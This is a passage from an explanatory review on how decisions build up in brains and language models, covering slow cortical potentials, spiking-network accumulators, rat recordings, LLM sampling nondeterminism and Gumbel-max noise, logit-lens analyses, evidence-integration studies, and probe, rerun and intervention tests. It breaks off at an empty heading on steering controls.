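A late decision doesn't require an accumulator. The voltage of the cortex drifts in slow waves called slow cortical potentials, some of which take more than ten seconds to complete a cycle. According to the slow-cortical-potential account, people are more likely to start a movement during the wave's negative phase, but they still decide just before they move.

Movements need to happen only slightly more often when the voltage is negative for the average to look like preparation. Suppose the voltage spends half its time at −10 microvolts and half at +10, and that 60 out of 100 movements happen while it is negative. The average voltage at the moment of movement is then 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2 microvolts. Because the voltage changes slowly, it is usually already negative a second before those 60 movements, and the average is close to zero only at earlier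 times. The average therefore shows a gentle negative ramp, even though 40 of the movements happened while the voltage was positive.

The waves continue whether or not an experiment is in progress, while the accumulator starts afresh on every trial. This difference should make the two accounts distinguishable, but existing experiments separate them poorly. Both accounts fit the slideshow result and the 2012 finding that people respond faster to a click when the voltage beforehand is more negative. Part of the difficulty is that the slow-potential account makes no exact predictions about waiting times or the shape of the ramp because, as Gavenas and colleagues point out, it has no mathematical formulation.

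Its proponents also suggest that the waves accompany a feeling of readiness that comes and goes. The interruption experiment does not necessarily contradict this. The voltage before the tone did not depend on people's answers, but the researchers had asked whether people were preparing to move, which may be a different question from whether they felt ready. They had also filtered out fluctuations slower than 0.1 cycles per second before the analysis, which removes much of the signal that the account is about. The two ideas could be combined by feeding the slow waves into an accumulator, much as Schurger did with his slow input noise.

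### From fast spikes to slow ramps

None of these models explains how the brain turns fast, irregular firing into slow drift. The 2012 accumulator retains traces of its past for a couple of seconds, but in a single neuron on its own, the effect of an incoming pulse fades within a few hundredths of a second. Researchers can test whether noise is enough to produce slow drift in a simulated network, because they know exactly what they have put in.

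Gavenas and colleagues report that a network of spiking neurons that extends the accumulator can account for activity before movements, both in single neurons and across the network. Each simulated neuron adds up incoming pulses and fires when it reaches its own threshold. The neurons form clusters, with stronger connections within clusters than between them, and inhibitory neurons make the clusters compete. When several neurons in one cluster happen to fire at nearly the same time, they excite their neighbours and, through the inhibitory neurons, quieten the other clusters.

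Slow synapses make this advantage last because new pulses arrive before the excitation from earlier ones has faded. A chance burst can therefore keep one cluster more active than the others for a second or more, until another fluctuation makes a different cluster more active. If a movement starts when one cluster's activity crosses a threshold, averaging the activity before many such movements produces a ramp that begins about two seconds before the movement, without any command to prepare.

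The network also explains a detail that a single accumulator does not. In recordings from the human medial frontal cortex, some neurons gradually fire more before a voluntary movement while others gradually fire less. In the network, neurons in the winning cluster ramp up and those in the suppressed clusters ramp down. Because neurons that ramp together belong to the same cluster, they should also tend to fire together before the ramp begins, and human recordings show that they do. This evidence supports the clustered wiring more directly than the idea that noise causes the movement.

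Brain-constrained models copy more of the brain's anatomy. They divide the simulated cortex into areas with realistic connections, and circuits form through learning as particular perceptions and actions are repeatedly paired. Afterwards the model receives only noise. Activity reverberates within the learned circuits and usually dies away, but occasionally it grows until a whole circuit becomes active at once, which represents carrying out the action. In such a model, the activity can begin in association areas and spread to motor areas, as it appears to do in the brain before a voluntary movement.

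Here noise and intent are largely compatible explanations. Noise determines which circuit's activity begins to grow, and when, and an active circuit counts as intent in the functional sense. A buildup could therefore start as a fluctuation and become an intention before it reaches the point of commitment.

### Variable timing in rats

Recordings from animals come closer to direct evidence because electrodes inside the brain can follow individual neurons on single trials. In one experiment, rats could wait for a delayed signal that brought a large reward, or give up and take a small reward at once. One group of neurons in the secondary motor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, became much more active in the last few hundred milliseconds before a rat gave up. The activity of other neurons predicted how long the rat would wait. Supporters of the noise model interpreted the first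 group as the accumulator and the second as its input.

Bogler and colleagues doubt this interpretation. Most of the activity that predicted the waiting time was brief and came around the start of the trial or before it. An accumulator's input should continue through the wait and be prominent while the accumulator is rising most steeply. They suggest the early activity might instead reflect something like the rat's expectation of when the large reward will come. If so, much of the timing may be settled near the start, as in the ballistic model.

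Another explanation is that activity jumps suddenly rather than climbing gradually. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network tends to return to after a small disturbance. It is metastable if it lasts for a while, until a large enough fluctuation moves the network into another pattern. In rats that had learned a fixed sequence of self-initiated actions, patterns in the secondary motor cortex followed one another in a reliable order, but the duration of each pattern varied widely from trial to trial. A network model reproduces this if the fluctuations are correlated across neurons. Independent fluctuations would largely cancel out, since the average of 10,000 independent neurons fluctuates only a hundredth as much as a single neuron. In the model, the correlated fluctuations arise in a loop between a large network and a smaller, simpler one.

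On this account, the sequence more or less fixes the next action, and noise determines when it happens. The average across trials can ramp up even if activity on no single trial does. Suppose activity jumps from 0 to 1 at some moment in the last second before each movement, with every moment equally likely. Half a second before the movement, half of the trials have jumped, so the average is 0.5. Over the full second, the average climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1, although activity on each trial is only ever 0 or 1. Bogler and colleagues raise the concern that averages can hide what happens on individual trials in decision research generally.

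### Adding up evidence or waiting for an extreme value

The problem is just as serious when experimenters control the evidence themselves. In one experiment, sixteen people looked at two overlaid striped patterns for 1.6 seconds and then reported which had the stronger contrast. On most trials the difference was slight. Without telling the participants, the researchers varied how long the difference lasted, from 0.2 seconds to the full 1.6. People were more accurate when it lasted longer, as you would expect if they were adding up evidence.

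But people might also do better without adding up evidence. In extreme-value detection, the brain checks each momentary sample of evidence separately and decides as soon as one exceeds a limit. A longer-lasting difference gives more chances for an extreme sample to point the right way. Models of this type fitted the accuracy data about as well as accumulation models did.

They then tried to separate the models using a positive voltage over the middle and back of the head, which grows while people assess evidence. Accumulation explains this growth directly. For extreme-value detection, the researchers assumed that each decision triggers a short pulse of fixed shape. The pulses start at different times across trials, so their average rises slowly. Both models could then match the accuracy and the voltage about equally well, once the researchers allowed for some starting bias and a limit that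 falls over time. They could rule out a different extreme-value model, in which the voltage follows the largest sample so far.

Other details in the data favour different models. The contrast difference was four times as large on the easy trials as on the hard ones. To fit the data, the accumulation model needed evidence 8.7 times as strong on the easy trials, while the extreme-value detection model needed evidence 4.9 times as strong, which is more plausible because it is closer to four. But signals related to preparing the button press already leaned towards the eventual choice before the evidence appeared, and the accumulation model reproduced this better.

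The experiment concerned perception, so it doesn't test the readiness potential directly. People also had to hold back their response until the end, so nobody could observe when they decided. A task with immediate responses might still distinguish the models. But the result matters for any argument from a buildup to its cause, because much the same average curve can come from deciding or from what follows a decision. In the accumulator, the voltage rises before commitment, while in the extreme-value model each pulse begins only after the decision.

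### What is still in dispute

For self-initiated movements, there is now little reason to date the decision to the start of the averaged ramp. Researchers disagree about what noise contributes, and how late. Bogler and colleagues suggest that the constant push in the accumulator could itself be a gradual buildup of the intention to move, and that the noise could be the kind of variability found in almost any task. In that case people would be heading towards a movement from the beginning of the trial, which fits Deecke's objection to Libet. If the push brings activity most of the way to the threshold, researchers should find a steep rise in activity at the start of every trial. Averages aligned to the movement would blur this rise because waiting times vary.

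Timing can look random without coming from accumulated noise. Someone who wants to be unpredictable could pick an arbitrary delay at the start and then wait it out. Their waiting times might look the same as an accumulator's, but they would have committed several seconds earlier. Bogler and colleagues note that it also matters whether the fluctuations in the model are truly random or merely unpredictable to the researcher. Some of what an EEG study treats as noise could carry decision-related information that the electrodes cannot resolve.

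A direct test would have to track the proposed fluctuations on single trials, including trials without movement, and show that they determine when a movement begins. Recordings from inside the human brain are the most promising way to do this, but so far researchers have used them mainly to document activity ramping up before movements that took place.

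## Does a language model have anything like noise, an accumulator or a threshold?

Nearly all the randomness in a language model comes from the sampling routine that draws each token, so, unlike noise in a brain, it is easy to find and replay. The model keeps no running total of these draws, and no fixed level triggers an output. Noise can build up only through the text, because each drawn token changes the computation of later ones. Evidence can build up too, and in two recent studies models combined it much better when they wrote out their reasoning.

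### Where chance comes in

A language model scores the possible next tokens in a forward pass, which runs the text through the model's layers. This pass contains no random step, so the same text and the same order of arithmetic always give the same scores.

However, computers round as they add, so the order of the arithmetic can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. A user's scores can therefore shift very slightly with the number of other people using the service.

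Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero so that it always took the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

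Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens in a small Qwen model. Moving a text from a batch of 1 to a batch of 32 changed the top-scoring token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19 per cent). The top two scores at each of these positions differed by less than 0.05. At this rate, if the changes were independent, about 43 per cent of 300-token texts would contain at least one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of graphics chips can also change the output, and that more precise 32-bit arithmetic removes nearly all of the variation.

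Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty prefer to describe the effect as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than as noise, since a batch of a given shape always gives the same result. For the user it still works as noise, because the number of other people on the server has nothing to do with whether 221 is prime. The effect matters only when two tokens are nearly tied.

### A race at every token

At ordinary temperatures, sampling adds far more randomness than rounding does. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, describe it using a standard result called the Gumbel-max trick. Drawing a token from the model's probabilities is equivalent to adding a separate random number to each token's score and taking the highest total:

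chosen token = the token *i* with the highest z(i) + T × g(i)

As before, *z* is the score and *T* is the temperature. Each *g* is a separate random draw from a Gumbel distribution. A computer can produce one by taking a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln *u*). The draws have a mean of about 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 1.28. The temperature multiplies them, so it sets the size of the noise, as *c* does in the 2012 accumulator.

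Suppose the model has only two options, "yes" with a score of 3 and "no" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks "no" if the random number for "no" exceeds the one for "yes" by more than 2. The difference between two Gumbel draws exceeds *d* with probability 1/(1 + e^d), so the model picks "no" about 12 per cent of the time and "yes" about 88 per cent, as the usual probability formula predicts. For example, if *u* is 0.3 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", the random numbers are −0.19 and 2.25. The totals are 2.81 and 3.25, so the model picks "no" despite its lower score. The table shows how the odds change with temperature while the gap stays at 2.

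| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |

This race differs from accumulation to a threshold in several ways. In the 2012 model, *x* retains traces of earlier noise, and nothing happens until it reaches the threshold. The token race uses new noise each time, and some token always wins, however low its total. If "yes" narrowly beats "no", the text and everything the model computes afterwards are the same as if "yes" had won easily.

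Random timing need not produce a buildup. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of starting its answer at each token, whatever it has written so far. It will start after about 100 tokens on average, but the wait will vary widely between runs. If a researcher aligns many runs to the start of the answer and averages the draws that came before it, the average will be flat, because those draws were independent of the one that started the answer. The ramp in the 2012 model depends on autocorrelation, which the draws in a language model lack.

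The text can supply the missing memory. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a preprint that compares brains with language models, points out that attention gives the model access to its internal vectors for earlier tokens, but the text determines those vectors. A random draw can therefore affect later computation only through the token it selects.

Random sampling of tokens may be enough to create an accumulator of noise. Suppose the word "probably" widens the later score gap in favour of "prime" by 0.2, "possibly" narrows it by 0.2, and the model chooses between such words many times while it reasons. The gap would then wander up and down much as *x* does. Once it was wide, later draws would seldom reverse it. At a temperature of 1, the other answer has a 12 per cent chance when the gap is 2 and a 0.7 per cent chance when it is 5. This resembles a gradual threshold. Whether real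 reasoning works this way is an empirical question, and some tokens probably matter far more than others.

### Replaying the luck

The Gumbel description lets researchers rerun a process with the same noise, which is impossible with a brain. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that recovers the random numbers behind a piece of student writing, changes the target score in the prompt, and generates the text again with the same numbers. Any difference in the new text comes from the change in the prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same idea to test interventions such as steering, and found that changes aimed at one trait, such as gender, also altered unrelated parts of the text.

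They also caution that the Gumbel race is only one possible account of how sampling works. Software can draw from the same probabilities in other ways, and two methods with identical probabilities can have different implications for what a particular text would have been if something had been different.

Replay also complicates the idea of commitment. If someone drew all the random numbers before the model wrote its first token, those numbers and the prompt would fix the whole text. But the model's activations would contain no information about the numbers it had yet to use, so no probe could read the outcome from them. A better test of whether the model itself has committed to an answer is to keep the text so far and generate the rest several times with new random numbers.

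### The rise across layers

The best-known way to display a buildup within a single token is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the step that normally turns the final vector into scores and applies it to the vector at an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would favour if it stopped there. Early layers may hold the information in a different format, so the tuned lens, a refinement from 2023, first passes the vector through a small translation step, trained separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

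*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* applied the logit lens to 20 true statements whose last word a model could work out only through an intermediate fact. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the correct word reached first place in the lens's ranking for 16 of the statements, between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, it did so for only 7, between layers 24 and 27. The preprint uses "commit layer" to mean the layer where the lens first ranks the correct word top, and does not claim that the model has decided at that point.

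For a fixed input, this rise cannot be accumulated noise, because running the same text through the model 1,000 times produces the same lens curve each time, apart from rounding differences. The 2012 accumulator would take a different path on every run. The lens curve shows successive stages of a calculation, a bit like the partial results in a long multiplication.

For the same reason, it isn't very useful to ask at which layer a model commits. The input fully determines the scores, so they are settled before the first layer begins, but the token isn't chosen until the draw after the last layer. In the two-token example, even if the lens ranked "yes" first from layer 20 onwards, the model would still write "no" 12 per cent of the time.

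### Does evidence add up across tokens?

An accumulator of evidence would have to work across tokens. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, looked for signs of one with a task modelled on psychology experiments. They showed seven language models a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, split 22 to 18. They inserted the reply "WAIT" after every letter but the last, then continued the same conversation in two ways, with the model either answering at once or reasoning first.

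A simple accumulator solves this task perfectly. It starts at zero, adds 1 for one target letter and subtracts 1 for the other, and the sign of the total at the end gives the answer. Every letter should therefore have the same influence on the answer, whenever it appeared. Xue and colleagues estimated the actual influence of each position by fitting:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

Here *y* is the difference between the model's final scores for the two answers, and each *x* is 1, −1 or 0, depending on the letter at that position. Psychologists call the set of weights *w* an integration kernel.

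When the models answered directly, their accuracy was about chance, and slightly below it in most conditions. The last few letters had by far the most influence on the answer, the first had a little, and those in the middle had hardly any. When the models reasoned first, they did better and the letters had nearly equal influence, even though the models still attended mostly to the two ends of the original sequence when answering. In the reasoning texts that the researchers inspected, the models usually went back through the letters and wrote down intermediate counts, then attended to those counts when giving the final answer.

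The uneven weights look like the work of a leaky accumulator, but Xue and colleagues warn that the kernel is "not an estimate of an internal accumulator". In a leaky accumulator, the influence of a letter at time *t* on the total at the final time *N* is proportional to:

w(t) × e^(−(N − t)/τ)

The first factor is the weight the letter received when it arrived, and the second is the share that has not yet leaked away, where a larger τ means a slower leak. The kernel measures only their product. If a letter ten turns before the end has half the influence of the last letter, the total may lose half its contents every ten turns, or there may be no leak and the earlier letter may have received half as much weight when it arrived. The same pattern could also arise without any accumulator.

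Xue and colleagues think that reasoning builds a count that direct answers lack. But they did not train probes to look for a count in the activations, so they acknowledge that one might already exist there and that reasoning merely makes it easier to use. They cite earlier work which found that a production model keeps a running count of characters in its activations to predict where a line will break. The models they tested were also fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters active for each token, so larger models may do better without reasoning.

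The written count is an accumulator of evidence, but it shows little sign of stopping at a threshold. An accumulator with a fixed threshold should finish much sooner when the evidence is lopsided. In this experiment, the reasoning was much longer for lists with more letters, but only slightly shorter when the difference between the counts was larger. The models seem to have mostly counted to the end of the list. This is a reasonable way to do the task, so the result doesn't rule out stopping at a threshold on other problems.

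Another experiment in the same study shows that confidence can rise without evidence accumulating. The models played ten games in a row without reasoning, and were told after each one whether they had been right. Over the ten games they became more confident on average but gave the correct answer a lower probability, and the last letter gained even more influence. A probe for confidence could therefore have shown a buildup across games while the answers got worse.

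In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from reasoning in a task where the player gathers the evidence. One of four buttons showed red 90 per cent of the time and the others half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to identify the biased button. When GPT-5 played 15 rounds without extended reasoning, its final choice had on average a 52 per cent probability of being correct, given what it had seen. With extended reasoning, this rose to 80 per cent. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor choices of which buttons to press by only 3.0.

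They also fitted each player's choices with a memory parameter, β. When β is zero, all the evidence counts equally. When it is positive, older evidence counts for less, so that at β = 0.1 evidence from ten rounds earlier counts 37 per cent as much as new evidence. When it is negative, early evidence counts most. Like the kernel, β describes behaviour, but Guiomar and colleagues also report that activations in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b followed the round-by-round course that their fitted model predicted. This suggests more directly that something inside a language model tracks accumulating evidence, though the correlation doesn't show that the model uses it to choose.

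In both tasks the evidence came from outside and arrived at known times, so these studies reveal little about whether noise alone can make a model drift towards an answer.

### Brains and language models on the same measure

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* attempts a direct comparison of what happens around commitment in the two systems. It is the work of a single author and has not been peer reviewed. The first version appeared in August 2026 and a corrected one in October. It describes how the activity of a group of neurons, or of a model, changes from one step to the next:

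next state = A × current state + B × outside input + noise

The matrix *A* captures what the preprint calls autonomous change, the part that comes from the system's own activity. The size of its largest eigenvalue is the fraction of the slowest-fading pattern of activity that remains after each step, so a value close to 1 means the pattern persists.

The brain data came from 12 rats that made choices based on a stream of clicks. Other researchers had already used the recordings to estimate when the rat committed on each trial, after which further clicks no longer influenced its choice. The average value for a 25-millisecond step rose from about 0.90 before commitment to about 0.93 afterwards. This corresponds to an increase from 35 to 48 per cent in the share of a pattern that remains after a quarter of a second, as if an accumulator leaked less once the decision was made.

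The rise is small, and it appeared in 75 of 115 recording sessions. One analysis that allowed for differences between rats could not rule out a rise of zero. The evidence that the rise follows commitment more closely than it follows the start of the clicks is also only modest, and it depends on which time windows the analysis uses. The researchers who first analysed these recordings had already reported a change of this kind at commitment, so the result is mainly a confirmation by another method.

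The preprint's language-model experiment measured persistence across tokens while five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters completed short factual statements. None of 54 tests found a significant rise, though most of the estimates were positive. The uncertainty intervals were between 0.5 and 2.9 wide, while the typical rise in the rats was only 0.016, so according to the preprint, the tests could neither detect nor exclude a rise of that size. The method is also unreliable when a system's input depends on its own previous state, as it does when a model takes the text it has just generated as input.

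The language-model test was also limited to the period around the first token of the answer word, so it would have missed the change if a model had committed to the word earlier. The models gave short answers, so the result doesn't cover long chains of thought.

The preprint reports a more general difference, but it depends partly on how many numbers are used to describe the input. Outside input explained about half of the step-to-step change in the language models and about a tenth or less in the brain recordings. However, the analysis used eight numbers for the models' input and only two for the rats'. When the author cut the input of two of the models to two numbers, they too appeared to be driven mostly by their own activity. When the author used eight numbers for both the models and the rats, the original difference returned.

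The best-controlled result comes from six types of small network trained on a simulated version of the click task. Three were recurrent, meaning their activity feeds back into itself. The other three were feedforward and included a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. All six reached nearly the same accuracy. Persistence rose more at commitment in the recurrent networks (p = 0.013), and the difference was clearer when the networks had to wait before responding (p = 0.00013). With that delay, all three recurrent types showed a larger rise than any feedforward type, but only one did without it.

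This suggests that the measure can detect the effect of recurrent connections, at least when a network has to hold on to a choice after the evidence has ended, as a rat does until it can act. A language model that has written "not prime" can instead attend to those words later, and they stay in the text without any activity to sustain them. So even a precise finding of no rise would not show that the model had failed to commit.

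## Which tests can separate a settled decision from wandering noise?

The most direct test is to restart a process several times from the same point, with new noise each time, and see whether the outcome changes. Probing tests whether a state carries information about the outcome, while intervention tests whether the state helps cause it. Two toy networks show what each test can detect, because their activity builds up in the same way on average even though only one network's output is settled in advance.

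### Two networks with the same ramp

The running-sum network starts at 0 and adds or subtracts 1, with equal probability, at each of 100 steps. It then outputs "positive" if the total is above zero and "negative" if it is below. If the total is zero, it picks one of the two with equal probability.

The switch network settles its output at step 0, when it tosses all 100 coins and stores that output in a hidden switch. It then shows the running sum on a readout, one step at a time. At the end, it copies its output from the switch, so the readout gradually reveals the outcome but plays no part in producing it.

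The total of 100 such steps has a standard deviation of 10. If a bell curve stands in for the exact distribution (the normal approximation, which all the figures below use), the totals above zero average 10 × √(2/π), or about 8. No step differs from any other, so each contributes an equal share:

average sum at step *n*, over runs that end positive = 0.08 × *n*

The runs that end positive average 2 at step 25, 4 at step 50 and 8 at step 100, a straight ramp upward. The runs that end negative average to the same ramp downward. The ramp appears without any threshold and with only a slight imbalance between steps up and steps down, since a run that ends positive has on average about 54 up and 46 down.

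Someone who recorded only the running sum could not tell the two networks apart, just as with the three coins that someone tossed in advance and then uncovered. Looking at single runs would not help either, because both networks' paths come from the same kind of coin tosses. The switch network is a plausible model of people, because people could also pick a random delay at the start and wait it out, as Bogler and colleagues suggest.

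### What a probe can find

A probe that reads the running sum at step *n* does best by guessing that the total will have the same sign. The chance that it is right is:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√(n/100))/π

This accuracy is 67 per cent at step 25, 75 per cent at step 50 and 90 per cent at step 90. In the switch network, a probe that reads the switch predicts the outcome correctly every time from step 0, but a probe that reads only the readout is still right just 67 per cent of the time at step 25 and 75 per cent at step 50, although the outcome is already settled.

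If the probe predicted the outcome perfectly from the start, on runs it had not seen before, that would be strong evidence that the outcome was settled. Accuracy that climbs from 67 to 75 per cent could come from either network.

### Running it again from the same point

An experimenter can test directly whether an outcome is settled by copying the state of a run at step *n* and letting two copies continue with separate coin tosses. Two copies of the switch network always end with the same output. For the running-sum network, the chance that they do, averaged over all runs, is 1/2 + arcsin(*n*/100)/π, which is 58 per cent from step 25, 67 per cent from step 50 and 86 per cent from step 90.

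Individual runs differ widely from these averages. If the sum is 0 at step 50, the two copies agree half the time. If it is 8, each copy has an 87 per cent chance of ending positive, and they agree 78 per cent of the time. If it is 20, both will almost certainly end positive. The running-sum network therefore has no single step at which it commits, and some runs are nearly settled long before others.

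The copies must include everything that affects the outcome. If the experimenter restored the switch network's readout but let the network set its switch again, the outcome would appear undecided. This is easier in a language model, because the text so far is enough to rebuild the activations.

The continuations also need new noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that if a model always takes its highest-scoring token, restarting it from any point on its own path reproduces the rest of that path. The final answer would therefore never change, even if the model had no early preference. For their own measurements, they calculate the probability the model gives each possible answer at each point.

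Experimenters also need to choose restart points without looking at how the runs ended. In the running-sum network, 13 per cent of runs that stand at 8 at step 50 end negative by chance. If someone selects only those runs, something may seem to have overturned a strong preference, but fresh continuations from the same points would still end positive 87 per cent of the time. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) avoided this problem in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, which studied whether further reasoning makes a model lose a correct answer. They took the first checkpoint at which each run held a correct answer, whatever happened later, and sampled four new continuations from each of the 379 resulting points.

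A few reruns can rule out only a large chance of a different ending. If 20 continuations all end the same way, that chance could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). With 100 matching continuations, the limit falls to 3 per cent.

Reruns can agree even when the network does not yet represent the outcome. Suppose the running-sum network adds up a fixed list of 100 numbers instead of coin tosses. Every rerun from step 0 gives the same output, but at step 0 the network has not added anything, so it does not yet represent the answer. Similarly, a language model that reliably carries out trial division could give the same answer about 221 on every rerun from a point where it does not yet represent that answer. To find out whether the rest of the list can still change the output, the experimenter has to change those numbers.

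Researchers cannot return a brain to an earlier state, but they can vary the evidence that arrives later. Luo, Kim and colleagues did this in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025), using the rat click task described earlier, in which the animals turn to the side with more clicks. They estimated the time of commitment on each trial from the activity of hundreds of neurons. These times varied widely and did not fall at a fixed interval from either the sound or the response. Clicks influenced the choice only if they came before the estimated time.

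This is expected if the decision is settled, although internal noise could in principle still change a choice that new evidence no longer affects. Experimenters cannot run even this test with Libet's task, because the subject receives no evidence for them to vary.

### Pushing the state

If a run of the running-sum network is at 0 at step 50 and the experimenter adds 4, the chance of a positive output rises from 50 to 71 per cent, because the sum of the remaining 50 steps has a standard deviation of about 7.1. Adding 4 to the switch network's readout does not change the output, which depends only on the switch. Intervening can therefore distinguish a state that helps produce the output from one that only reflects it.

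An intervention that changes the output doesn't show whether the outcome was settled. If the experimenter flips the switch, the output changes every time, even though the outcome had been settled since step 0. Similarly, adding 4 to the running sum raises the share of positive outputs, averaged over all runs, from 50 to 66 per cent, whether the 4 is added at step 1 or after step 100, just before the network reads the total. After step 100, all the noise has already been added, so the outcome can't change unless someone interferes.

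A push that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the experimenter may have pushed a readout, missed the state that matters or pushed too weakly. But a large enough push can force almost any output. Adding 40 at step 50 would make a positive output almost certain, but the running sum almost never gets that high by itself, so we would learn little from the result about how the network normally reaches its output.

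### A coin tossed halfway

A third network, the late-switch network, does nothing until step 50. It then tosses a single coin, stores the result in a switch, and gradually reveals it on a readout over the remaining steps. The table compares all three networks. For the two networks with switches, the probe reads the switch, and the tests at step 50 come just after the coin toss.

| Test | Switch network | Running-sum network | Late-switch network |
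|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at step 25 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Probe accuracy at step 50 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Two reruns agree, from step 25 | 100% | 58% | 50% |
| Two reruns agree, from step 50 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Two reruns agree, from step 90 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Adding 4 to the sum or readout at step 50 | No effect | From 50% to 71% positive, if the sum was 0 | No effect |

Chance alone chooses the late-switch network's output, but the output is settled from step 50 onwards. The switch also counts as intent in the functional sense. Whether chance chose an outcome is therefore a separate question from whether the outcome is settled. Evidence that noise started a movement or tipped an answer does not show that the later buildup was still undecided, and evidence that the outcome was settled early does not rule out that chance alone settled it.

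### Lining up the runs

Runs vary in length, so their average depends on which event researchers align them to. Suppose a readout rests at 0 between runs and always jumps to 8 ten steps after a run starts. The output follows 1 to 100 steps after the jump, with every wait equally likely. The average jumps at step 10 if researchers align the runs to their start. If they align the runs to the output instead, the average rises in a straight line over the last 100 steps, even though the readout doesn't rise gradually in any single run.

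Aligning runs to their start can also mislead, because runs drop out of the average as they finish. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with four runs, three of which hold correct answers. If two of the correct runs finish early, accuracy among the remaining runs falls from 75 to 50 per cent, although no answer has changed. Following the same set of runs throughout avoids this problem.

The comparison should also include runs without an output. Suppose the running-sum network produces an output only if its total ends above 11, which happens in about 14 per cent of runs. In those runs the sum averages 8 at step 50. But a sum of 8 at that step doesn't reliably predict an output, because only about a third of all runs that reach it then produce one. The slideshow experiment at Chapman University included trials without movement for this reason.

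Recording single runs avoids the blur of averaging, but it does not always show whether activity climbs or jumps. Neuroscientists have disagreed about this in the parietal cortex of monkeys, where neurons' average activity ramps up while the animals judge moving dots. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making”*, rejected a claim that single neurons jump, saying it rested on unsupported assumptions about when the animal accumulates evidence. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* then compared extended versions of the jump and ramp models. When the models allowed for more realistic firing patterns, the jump model fitted more neurons than the ramp model did. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* used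 recordings from many of these neurons at once, and supports a noisy accumulator on single trials.

The same difficulty arose in *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a study of dopamine signals before self-timed movements. A ramp was the best fit for about half of its single trials and a jump for the other half, although other evidence led the researchers to favour ramps. Even knowing which was correct would not show when the commitment happened, because the switch network's readout wanders up and down for 100 steps after the outcome is settled.

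### Controls for probes

Probes can succeed for reasons unrelated to the coming output. Neighbouring steps of a run resemble each other, so if some steps from a run are in the training data and others are in the test data, the probe may succeed by matching test steps to training steps from the same run. Fifty runs of 100 steps each provide 5,000 states but only 50 independent outcomes. Researchers should therefore keep all the states from a run, and preferably from all runs on the same question, together in either the training data or the test data.

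The probe also needs testing on prompts worded differently from those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict, at each point in a response, how strongly a small Qwen model leaned towards "yes" or "no". The predictions correlated with the true values at about 0.95 when the training and test prompts shared a format. When the researchers trained on other formats and tested on a new wording, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. A probe trained on all the formats together worked well, so the model encoded the information in every format, but not in the same way.

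Control labels show how much a probe can learn without the information of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for probes that read grammatical properties of words. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe on these labels. Selectivity is the gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones. A probe that does almost as well on the random labels may have succeeded by memorising.

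Researchers disagree about how to build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that fixed random labels create an unnaturally simple task, best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on control labels dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity does not cleanly measure the probe's own contribution.

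A control for a buildup over time has to preserve whatever else changes during a run. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this by giving each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. Position in the text needs a separate control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) copied single internal states from a chain of thought into a run without reasoning and labelled each state by whether the model then answered correctly. Earlier states led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could predict the label partly by detecting how far the reasoning had got.

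One control probe was trained on random labels that depended only on position, and another on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance, the real probes for a Llama model averaged 0.84 across 25 tasks, against 0.62 and 0.55 for the two controls. Position could therefore explain some of the score, but not most of it.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information, and none can rescue a negative result.

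### Controls for steering

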